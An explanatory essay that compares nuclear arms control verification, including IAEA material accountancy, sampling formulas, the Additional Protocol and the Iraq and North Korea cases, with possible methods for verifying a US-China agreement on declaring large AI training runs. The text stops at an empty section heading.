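# Arms control verification precedents and their transferability to AI

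## What does verification do, and what would an AI agreement ask of it?

Verification is the process by which the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. The term comes mostly from arms control, where governments have about seventy years of practice. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, measure the uranium and plutonium in civilian nuclear plants. Other inspectors visit chemical factories, American and Soviet officers counted each other's missiles, and a worldwide network of seismometers and other sensors detects underground explosions. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors. Now that states are competing over AI, researchers and some officials are asking which of these methods would work for an agreement to limit, or only to reveal, how each side develops it.

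Monitoring is the part of verification that gathers data, such as satellite pictures, sensor readings and inspectors' notes. Verification also involves comparing the data with the text of the agreement and interpreting them. Governments, or a body they have set up, make the final judgement of compliance. A seismograph can record the size and location of a tremor, but people must decide whether it was a forbidden test and whether to accuse anybody of it. They also have allies, elections and other intelligence to consider.

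In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to settle doubtful cases on site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley, writing in the online military affairs journal War on the Rocks in August 2026, points out that both numbers were political estimates of how much doubt a government could tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checking.

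### Finding violations, and finding them in time

Nearly every regime begins with a declaration, a party's formal statement of what it holds or does. Inspectors want to know whether the declaration is correct, meaning that what the party declared is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that the party declared everything it should have. Correctness is easier to check because inspectors know where to look. If a party declares 400 items in a certain building, inspectors can visit and count them. An undeclared item has no listed location, so finding it requires searching a whole country or noticing some trace, such as purchases, traffic or power use, that the declared sites don't account for.

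No search is certain to succeed, so specialists speak of a detection probability, the chance that the checks find a violation of a given size within a given time. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring has a 20% chance of finding a hidden facility in any one month, independently of the other months. The chance of having found it rises to 74% after six months (1 − 0.8⁶) and 93% after a year. Whether this is good monitoring depends on what the violator can finish in the meantime. It is excellent against a factory that needs three years to turn out a useful arsenal, but close to worthless against a violation that takes three weeks.

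Sensitive checks also produce false alarms. If 200 honest sites each undergo a monthly check with a 1% false alarm rate, the 2,400 checks a year will produce about 24 false alarms. If there is also one real violation, any given alarm is far more likely to be false than real. Someone has to investigate every alarm, usually by asking for more access than the host wants to give, and a government that has raised two dozen false alarms will have trouble persuading its allies that the next one is real. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces these errors but misses more real violations.

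American officials summarized these considerations in a standard of "effective" verification. Paul Nitze, who advised Ronald Reagan on arms control, gave the Senate the usual formulation in 1988, during its hearings on the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He said that if the Soviet Union exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect this in time to respond and deny the Soviets the benefit. The standard tolerates small violations, because a few warheads above a limit of thousands change very little and catching them would require inspectors everywhere. But it also requires a government to have a response available, since early detection is worth little without one. For any new technology, then, negotiators have to work out which violations are significant and how quickly they must be detected.

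### Two kinds of nuclear verification

People who apply nuclear history to AI tend to conflate two quite different practices. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay Panda wrote with James McKeon, distinguishes them. Both writers come from nuclear weapons policy, and they wrote the essay for the people now designing checks on AI.

The IAEA does the first kind, called *intra*-state verification. Its inspectors go into a country and try to confirm that its civilian nuclear industry really is civilian. They aim to detect, in good time, the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the IAEA's term for roughly the amount needed to make one bomb. A state that refuses the checks or breaks their terms is in non-compliance. The inspectors work for an international agency, and the finding is made by its board, on which many governments sit.

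In arms control proper, two or more rival states agree on a restriction, and each monitors whether the others comply. The aim may be to cap missile numbers, stop nuclear tests, or only make each side's forces more visible. Panda and McKeon stress that this kind of verification has no general form. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles put inspectors deep inside the other side's military sites, while the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely by remote sensors. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, each party judges the evidence for itself.

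They also argue that verification is worth having because, without it, governments find it harder to ignore the worst case as a technology's possible consequences grow more severe. American planners, for example, never really stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Information about what a rival is doing gives planners something else to work from. They think technology has limited nuclear verification at times, but that domestic and international politics have limited it more, and they expect the same for AI. The 1963 talks only partly support this view. The dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven was political, but it arose because seismology left a gap in verification.

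### Chips, compute and weights

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that a program combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. The weights start out useless, and computers adjust them repeatedly, using an enormous body of data, until the outputs are good. This whole computation is called a training run. Developers also use the term for a later computation that substantially improves an existing model.

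The amount of computation, or compute, can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Large runs take so many that people write the totals as powers of ten. Ordinary processors are too slow for these runs, so developers use AI chips, specialised processors that do many operations at once. They wire thousands of these chips together in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling.

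The physical side of AI training is encouraging for verifiers, because a training cluster is an industrial installation that draws power, gives off heat and depends on a supply chain with few suppliers. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, a difficulty that Daley emphasises. Once a training run is over, the weights are a file, and whoever holds it can copy it and carry it away. A state caught with surplus missiles can destroy them in front of inspectors, but deleting a file in front of them would not show that no copies exist elsewhere. This is a strong reason to verify while the chips are still running.

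### A case to test the methods on

Daley's article in War on the Rocks contains a reference case well suited to comparison with arms control. The United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a specified amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers. A run above this threshold is a violation unless its owner declares it and accepts monitoring. From here on, the parties are two rival states and the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure chosen for illustration.

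This bargain gives each side earlier warning of the other's progress. Neither gives up any capability, and both can keep building larger models, so it is less restrictive than a cap. Daley states that the bargain makes sense only if both sides expect development to continue, neither thinks a short lead will become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency scramble to catch up with a secret project would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A state that believes its lead could become decisive has little reason to join, because warning would help the other side close the gap. Daley assumes that a basis for agreement exists without trying to prove it, and no verification method can create one.

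The system Daley sketches draws on each nuclear tradition. Like the IAEA, it would mostly monitor commercial activity inside a state, but its parties are rivals who will each want to judge the evidence themselves. National law in both countries would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A technical secretariat that the two states govern jointly would receive narrowly specified reports and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence pointed to a breach, the secretariat would ask for managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. Daley worries most that every measure that gives more assurance may also expose more secrets. He also notes that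 considering only two countries is a simplification, since other states host chips and cloud services that either side could use.

Correctness and completeness apply directly to an AI agreement. A declaration that a certain data centre will spend 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP between March and May is correct if the run has that size and location. The set of declarations is complete if it includes every run above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Since a declared run is lawful at any size, the serious way to cheat is to leave a run undeclared, so verification mainly has to check completeness. A developer could also split one run among several firms or countries so that each part stays below 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors who saw every part might still fail to add them up.

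The length of a hidden run depends on the number and speed of the chips. Suppose a chip can do at most 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but achieves 40% of this in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. It then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a single chip 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer can use a few chips for a long time or many chips for a short time. The last column below repeats the calculation for a chip two and a half times as fast.

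| Chips in the run | Chip of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Chip of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | about 8 years | about 3 years |
| 10,000 | about 290 days | about 116 days |
| 100,000 | about 29 days | about 12 days |

The slower chip is about as fast as Nvidia's H200. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H200 as still the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faster chips are already in use elsewhere, and each new generation shortens the times further. Better training methods also let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

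Suppose the hypothetical monitor from earlier, with its one-in-five chance of detection at each monthly check, were applied to the runs in the table. A run on 10,000 of the slower chips lasts through nine checks, so the chance of catching it before it ends is about 87%. A run on 100,000 of them lasts through at most one check, so the chance is at most 20%. With the faster chips, the larger run can start and finish between two checks. These figures understate the chance of catching the larger runs, since 100,000 chips in one place are much harder to hide than 10,000 and each check should be more likely to detect them. But a violation would have to be detected within weeks, whereas the missile treaties could often allow months or years, and once the run ends the violator has a file that nobody can reliably take back.

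### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No such AI agreement exists. The United States and China set up a dialogue in September 2026, after a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Both provide for an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

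Governments choose what to share through a channel of this sort. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The running case also needs both, so a working channel would be a modest start on it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

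The other instrument of that month is a domestic accord between Trump and six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories met administration officials in early December and agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors provide some outside scrutiny, but each company hires its own, and the arrangement gives foreign governments no evidence.

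Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump, back in Washington, announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing. Bessent said that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have not yet defined a "major" action. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies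 rent in data centres abroad.

There is less public evidence of the dialogue itself. Its next exchange was due by November. In a speech shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. AsiaOne, KJZZ and VOA reported what the leaders said at the summit but didn't mention a session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing practices. The dialogue may have met privately.

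## Can AI chips be accounted for like nuclear material?

IAEA inspectors check a declaration of nuclear material by examining the records and comparing them with the material itself. The Agency calls this material accountancy, and it is the core of safeguards, the checks the IAEA uses to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The rules are in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's template for agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons. AI chips are also valuable physical objects, and only a handful of factories make them, so several writers have proposed tracking them in a similar way.

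### How the IAEA keeps the books

A state divides its nuclear industry into material balance areas. An area can be a whole plant or part of one, but the operator must be able to measure all nuclear material that crosses its boundary and take stock of all the material inside. The operator keeps accounting records of every batch and operating records of how the plant ran. The state reports each change in stock to the IAEA within 30 days after the end of the month in which it happened. The operator also periodically takes a physical inventory, measuring all the material in the area, and the state reports the result. IAEA inspectors compare the state's reports with the operator's records and make their own measurements.

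At the end of each period they calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A store that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg should hold 550 kg. If the measured stock is 548 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Under the 1972 text, the IAEA reports this figure for each area, with its limits of accuracy, as its technical conclusion.

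Inspectors also need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly enough material for one bomb. It sets this at 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235, the fissile isotope), at 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in processing and manufacturing the bomb.

How quickly inspectors should notice a loss depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA's estimates run from 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal to between 3 and 12 months for low-enriched uranium. In the glossary's 2001 edition, the IAEA turned such estimates into goals for detection:

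- one month for weapon-usable material outside irradiated fuel
- three months for weapon-usable material still inside it
- one year for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor

The Agency could set longer goals for a state once it had concluded that the state had no undeclared material. It now sets targets state by state.

### Why weighing leaves a gap

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium. While the plutonium moves through tanks and pipes, the operator has to calculate its amount from volumes and concentrations, and every measurement carries some error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when such a plant closes its balance under normal conditions. For a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Since this is a standard error, the balance will be off by more than 80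 kg in about one year out of three, even if nobody diverts any plutonium.

If inspectors set their alarm so that a plant with no diversion triggers it in only 1% of years, the balance has to show about 186 kg missing before they react. A state that took 8 kg during the year would raise the probability of an alarm only from 1% to about 1.3%. It would have to take about 290 kg, enough for 36 bombs by the IAEA's measure, before that probability reached 90%. These figures assume normally distributed errors. The state doesn't need to falsify its records, because the loss they show looks like measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

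Inspectors can shrink the gap by closing the balance more often, which the IAEA calls near real time accountancy. A one-month balance at the same plant covers about 667 kg of plutonium, so a 1% error is about 7 kg. A state that took 24 kg in a single month would face a 90% chance of an alarm, compared with about 2% under the annual balance. The method works less well against a state that takes a little every month, because part of the error comes from instruments that are off by the same amount each time, and repeating the measurement doesn't remove that part.

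Inspectors therefore test the operator's instruments, take their own samples for analysis and keep a running total of unaccounted material over several periods. They also compare the plant with its declared design and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone moved material between measurements. At a large reprocessing plant, accounting records don't provide enough assurance without these other checks.

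### Counting chips

Chips should be much easier to account for, because an inspector can count them. The IAEA already treats countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, differently from liquids and powders. For countable items, the material unaccounted for should be zero. Any other result indicates a problem that somebody has to investigate, perhaps a bookkeeping mistake.

For example, the balance area might be a campus of data centres that opens the year with 90,000 AI chips, receives 12,000 and sends away or scraps 2,000, so the books show 100,000. If a full count finds 99,000, measurement error can't explain the difference, so either 1,000 chips are missing or the books are wrong.

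A full count of 100,000 chips would be slow and would disrupt the site. Inspectors can check a random sample instead, and the IAEA has a formula for its size:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items on the list, d is the number of missing items the inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the risk they will accept of drawing a sample that contains none of the missing items. With 100,000 chips listed, 1,000 of them missing and β at 5%, the sample size n comes to 300. This small sample is enough because each draw has a 99% chance of picking a chip that is present, and the chance of this happening 300 times in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

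| Missing chips among 100,000 | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 25,887 |

Small thefts are expensive to detect, but they hardly matter in the running example because ten missing chips would take centuries to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

The result depends on the inspectors choosing chips at random after the host has committed to a list. A host that can predict the choice will put real chips where the inspectors will look. The chips must also stay in place during the check. The IAEA's glossary lists borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection as a concealment method, and servers are easier to borrow than plutonium.

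Inspectors must also be able to confirm that each object they check is the chip on the list. The simplest form of the formula assumes that they never make a mistake. A dishonest host could install a dead or cheaper chip with a copied serial number, much as a state might substitute dummy fuel assemblies. If inspectors recognise a fake only half the time, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of revealing that the 1,000 chips are missing, and they need to sample about 600 to return to 95%.

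Auditors could do part of the accounting electronically. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. Belfield would add inspections for tampering and compare the findings with the operator's reports. A challenge identifies a particular chip only if nobody can copy the chip's secret key to another machine.

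Inspectors would also find honest mistakes. If one entry in a thousand is wrong because a technician forgot to record replacing a faulty board, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one such error. When the IAEA finds a defect, it takes a second sample. A chip agreement would need the same procedure, and a rule for how many unexplained entries justify an accusation.

Scrap is an easier way to cheat. Suppose 3% of the chips on the campus fail in a year. The operator could write off 1,000 working chips along with the 3,000 dead ones, ship the working ones elsewhere, and still have a balance of zero. The IAEA watches for false entries under waste and discards at nuclear plants for this reason. Inspectors would have to see the scrapped chips, or at least a random sample of them, before anyone destroyed them.

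### The missing first entry

The equation for material unaccounted for starts with the opening stock. A state that accepts the IAEA's standard agreement must report all its nuclear material soon after the agreement takes effect, and inspectors can visit to verify that report. The IAEA then builds a single inventory for the country and updates it from later reports.

Nobody has a verified inventory of this kind for AI chips. Manufacturers know what they sold, but many chips have since passed through server builders, cloud companies and resellers, and smugglers have moved some of them. If a state left 50,000 chips off its first declaration, every later balance could still show no chips missing. Random sampling wouldn't reveal them either, because inspectors can only sample from the chips the state declared.

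An incomplete initial inventory is a less lasting problem for chips than for plutonium, which stays usable for generations. Chips wear out, and newer ones do the same work faster, so a register that tracked every new chip from the factory onwards would cover a growing share of the world's useful compute. Hidden old chips would still matter for some years, and better training methods could keep them useful for longer.

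Accounting for chips also poses a political difficulty that the nuclear precedent tends to obscure, because the United States and China have never had to open their entire nuclear stocks to this kind of audit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires such audits only of states without nuclear weapons. A chip agreement between the United States and China would require both governments to make a complete initial declaration of their chips.

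### Compute is a flow

Even a perfect chip register would leave most of the running case unverified, because the agreement covers training runs and a register covers hardware. To make a bomb, a state has to take plutonium out of its civilian stock, which leaves a gap in the accounts, but it can train a model without moving any chips. At the speeds assumed earlier for the slower chip, the 100,000 chips on the campus could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, and inspectors would still find every chip in its rack afterwards. They can use the inventory to work out the most the site could have computed in a given time, but they need some other record of what it did compute.

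Nuclear safeguards offer a partial precedent for tracking how AI chips are used. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium while it runs, so counting fuel rods doesn't show how much plutonium they contain. The operator's records of the heat produced help inspectors determine the amount. A data centre could keep a similar log of chip-days and the jobs that used them. Inspectors would subtract the chip-days declared for training runs, customer work, research and idle time from the total available, and ask about any remainder.

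But this replaces counting chips with measuring their use, which has the same weakness as measuring material at the reprocessing plant. A country with 3 million of the slower chips would have about 1.1 billion chip-days available a year. If its logs had a standard error of 1%, that would be 11 million chip-days. A training run at the threshold takes about 2.9 million, so nearly four undeclared runs would fit within that error.

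As with plutonium, accounting works better when it is done more often and over smaller areas. For one campus of 100,000 chips, 1% of a month's capacity is 30,000 chip-days, about a hundredth of a threshold run. Hiding the entire run there in a month would take nearly all the campus's capacity, far too much to pass off as an error in the logs. To stay hidden, the state would have to spread the run thinly, for example by using less than 0.3% of the capacity of each of thirty such campuses over a year. Engineers might not be able to make such a scattered run work, but Belfield lists advances in distributed training among the developments that would weaken the case for a compute-based regime.

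Military chips would create another gap in the accounting. Under the 1972 text, a state can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that its commitments allow, and submarine reactors are the standard example. The state must tell the IAEA the total amount withdrawn, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Armed forces would very likely ask for a similar exemption for their computers. A military data centre outside the accounts could carry out any training run, so the exemption would have to be narrow or absent in the running example.

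### How many missing chips would matter?

A bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium together in one place. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg is a convention with allowances built in, but it reflects the minimum mass a chain reaction requires. Training has no equivalent minimum, because half as many chips can usually do the same work in twice the time. The number of chips that matters therefore depends on two figures that negotiators choose, the compute threshold and the time inspectors have to notice a violation. The numbers below use the running case's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and the two chips compared earlier.

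| Time allowed for detection | Chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second needed to finish a run | Chips of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | about 96,000 | about 39,000 |
| 90 days | about 32,000 | about 13,000 |
| 1 year | about 7,900 | about 3,200 |

Suppose the parties set the significant number at 3,200 chips, the smallest in the table. In a country with 3 million registered chips, inspectors could draw about 2,800 at random from the national register as a single list. If 3,200 chips were missing, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of discovering at least one of the losses. That is a modest workload for a country's entire stock, and it is the best arithmetic argument for chip accountancy. However, inspectors would have to repeat the check at least once a year, and the significant number would fall with each faster generation of chips. A stolen chip can also be used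 as soon as someone plugs it in, whereas plutonium still has to be made into metal parts.

The agreement would also need a lower limit, so that owners don't have to register every gaming computer. The nuclear rules offer a sensible model. The IAEA exempts small amounts of material at a state's request, but the ceiling applies to the country as a whole. For plutonium and enriched uranium together, that ceiling is one kilogram by a weighted formula. Exempting each owner of fewer than 500 chips would be much riskier, because about seven such owners could together hold the 3,200 chips.

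### The case for comparing compute with uranium

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the comparison between nuclear material and compute is better than many people believe. He argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that chip supply chains are much easier to monitor. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines for printing them. By contrast, nine states have nuclear weapons, and he thinks there may soon be ten.

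The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, controls trade in dual-use goods, meaning goods with both permitted and prohibited uses. Belfield reports that each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. The resulting proposal would start by giving each advanced chip a unique identity and setting up a registry, and would later add a chain of custody and random audits.

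Such concentration would help most with new chips. Inspectors could check owners' declarations against manufacturers' sales records, much as the IAEA matches nuclear shipments against receipts. It would help less if the rivals didn't share suppliers. TSMC and ASML are in places friendly to the United States, so Beijing would have to trust records from U.S. partners. Washington would want equal access to Chinese chip factories, and U.S. export controls give China a reason to build more of them.

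Brundage also sees limits to the comparison. He expects that inspectors could keep track of the ten largest data centres, each a multibillion-dollar investment, but would find the top hundred much harder and the top thousand harder still. Inspectors might also struggle to learn whether a company had switched off an important safety feature. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb. Brundage thinks it plausible, though not certain, that some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or less, and even an accurate inventory would not give warning of them.

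Other critics object more to creating an IAEA-style agency than to comparing chips with nuclear material. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, points out that the IAEA can inspect and report but cannot punish, so enforcement depends on the UN Security Council and the major powers. He adds that governments founded the IAEA after atomic weapons had made the danger clear, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when AI will threaten global security. These are good reasons not to expect too much from a new agency, but they don't bear on whether inspectors can count chips.

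### Twenty-four nuclear tools, one at a time

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looks for an AI counterpart to each, for both model development and compute. Krawec groups the tools by information source: the state, the IAEA's own work in the field, or other sources such as news reports and satellite images. Each tool is then judged on its technical difficulty, whether it needs several governments to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could be ready. Krawec sets aside the argument over whether AI needs its own IAEA.

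An open-source database, for example, gets a high rating. The IAEA's version collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts correct the automatic labels by hand. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from any state or company. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating, because companies already publish some information about their models but can stop at any time. A hardware inventory, the counterpart of the IAEA's itemised list of nuclear material, gets a low rating. Operators would confidentially declare their chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems, but Krawec doubts that this can happen before there is a central body with the power to require it.

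These ratings are one researcher's judgements about what people could set up soon, and they don't measure how much each tool would reveal about cheating. Inventories are rated low because the institution they need doesn't exist. In the running case, the two states have already agreed to create a joint secretariat and pass the laws it needs, which largely removes that obstacle, so a hardware inventory should be one of the first things the secretariat requests. The open-source database would still be worth having, because a news report or planning application can reveal a data centre that no inventory lists.

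## How do inspectors find what a state has not declared?

Material accountancy covers only what a state has declared, and before 1991 the IAEA had little practice looking for anything else. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, and found nothing seriously wrong with the declared stock. During the same years, Iraq was building an undeclared industry to enrich uranium for a bomb.

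### Iraq before 1991

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Iraq's main method was to electrically charge uranium atoms and send them past powerful magnets, which bend the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more, so collectors can catch it separately. The United States used the same method for the Hiroshima bomb. Iraq began this work at Tuwaitha in 1982, after Israel bombed a reactor there, and aimed for 93% enrichment, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*.

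Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, valued Iraq's programme at perhaps $5–10 billion over ten years and estimated its staff at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They judged that one enrichment factory had brought Iraq within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb. Kay had led one of the inspection teams that uncovered the programme.

Some of the enrichment research took place at Tuwaitha itself, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Inspectors visited the site to check declared material at agreed points, but they had no routine right to enter neighbouring buildings. Iraq fed its magnets with undeclared uranium, so the programme left no discrepancy in the accounts of declared material. The IAEA could request special inspections elsewhere, but had never done so to search for a secret plant. *Negotiating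 Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) says safeguards had focused on declared material in declared facilities "as a practical matter", which suggests that habit was as much to blame as law.

After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights in Iraq. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) recounts that the team soon located most of the safeguarded material, and that Iraqi staff showed inspectors the pits in farmland where they had buried irradiated uranium during the bombing. Iraq's declaration was largely correct but far from complete. Between June and September, inspectors discovered two industrial-scale plants for magnetic separation, according to ISRI, a research institute in Geneva.

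At least one outsider, Gsponer, says in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he had concluded in 1979 that Iraq meant to use this method. This is his own account, written long afterwards, but it points to a real weakness, because the IAEA then had no regular system for collecting such leads and comparing them with what a state had declared.

### Two opening declarations

The next two tests involved states that had just accepted full safeguards and had to declare everything they held. In its declaration of May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990.

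Inspectors could check the date of separation because one of plutonium's isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 at about 5% a year. Chemical separation removes the americium, so a laboratory can use the amount in a sample to work out how long ago the plutonium was separated. The North Korean samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same operation.

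The analysis proved that the declaration was false, but it couldn't show how much plutonium was missing. To find out, inspectors needed to examine two sites they suspected held more waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, after secretly building six bombs and taking them apart. It didn't admit this publicly until 1993. Inspectors had to judge whether it had declared all its bomb material, so they worked through years of operating records from the enrichment plants and estimated how much highly enriched uranium those plants should have produced. South Africa also granted what Mayhew and colleagues call "any time, anywhere" access, which let the IAEA reconstruct the old programme. The IAEA found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

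Such a finding is not proof, because estimates of past production have the same measurement errors as any other material balance, and a few kilograms could go undetected. Still, a false history would have had to match daily plant logs, the physical state of the buildings and the recollections of the staff. An honest state can easily provide all of these if it has kept the records. Most operators of AI chips have had no reason to keep such records for an inspector.

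### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA began with what its existing powers allowed. It collected news reports, scientific papers, commercial data and information from governments, and took samples at places its inspectors already visited to look for traces of undeclared work. Other measures needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the Agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which a state signs in addition to its safeguards agreement.

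A state with a protocol in force must declare its uranium mines, its relevant research, its factories for items such as centrifuge parts, and the use of every building on a nuclear site, as well as its nuclear material. This gives analysts more statements to compare with other evidence. For example, a state that hides an enrichment plant must also give an innocent explanation for the workshop that makes the plant's parts.

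Inspectors may follow up with complementary access, a visit to settle a question or to check that nothing undeclared is present. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. For a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting, it can cut this to two hours, or less in exceptional cases. Under this rule, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the neighboring buildings, leaving little time to move heavy equipment.

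The Agency can also ask to take environmental samples at a place the state hasn't declared. If the state can't provide access, it must try to satisfy the request nearby or by other means. These rights are therefore much weaker than what South Africa offered, and inspectors still need a reason to pick one place in a country. Most of those reasons come from outside information. In 2025 the Agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

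The IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force on 30 June 2025. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* records that Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, which brings the total to 146 if nothing else has changed. The work is slow. According to the same statement, the IAEA had concluded for 75 states that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use, and was still evaluating another 63.

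Signing the protocol is voluntary, and Brazil opposes making it the standard for all states, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website. A proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Those terms would not have given inspectors access to Iraq's undeclared production plants away from Tuwaitha.

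### Why a swipe works

The most useful new tool was a cotton cloth, which an inspector wipes over a wall, pipe or ventilation duct, seals in a bag and sends to a laboratory. Plants that handle uranium release tiny particles that settle in cracks and on ledges, and workers carry them outside on their shoes and clothes.

A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms, enough for an instrument to measure the share of uranium-235. That share is about 0.7% in natural uranium. A reading of 60% or 90% means that somebody enriched it, because no natural process today produces such levels. Laboratories can measure particles one by one, so they can find a few grains of highly enriched uranium even among thousands of ordinary ones.

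To hide undeclared nuclear work, a state has to remove practically all of the dust it leaves, and cleaning removes only most of it. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at an electrical plant in Iran (CNN, *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, 2026), although Iran had refurbished the building before letting them take samples. The isotopes last for millions of years, so the state can't wait for them to decay either.

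The method works only if someone first gets inspectors to the right building. A positive result shows where enriched uranium has been, but it may not show who enriched it, because particles can arrive on second-hand equipment.

### Misses, and one notable success

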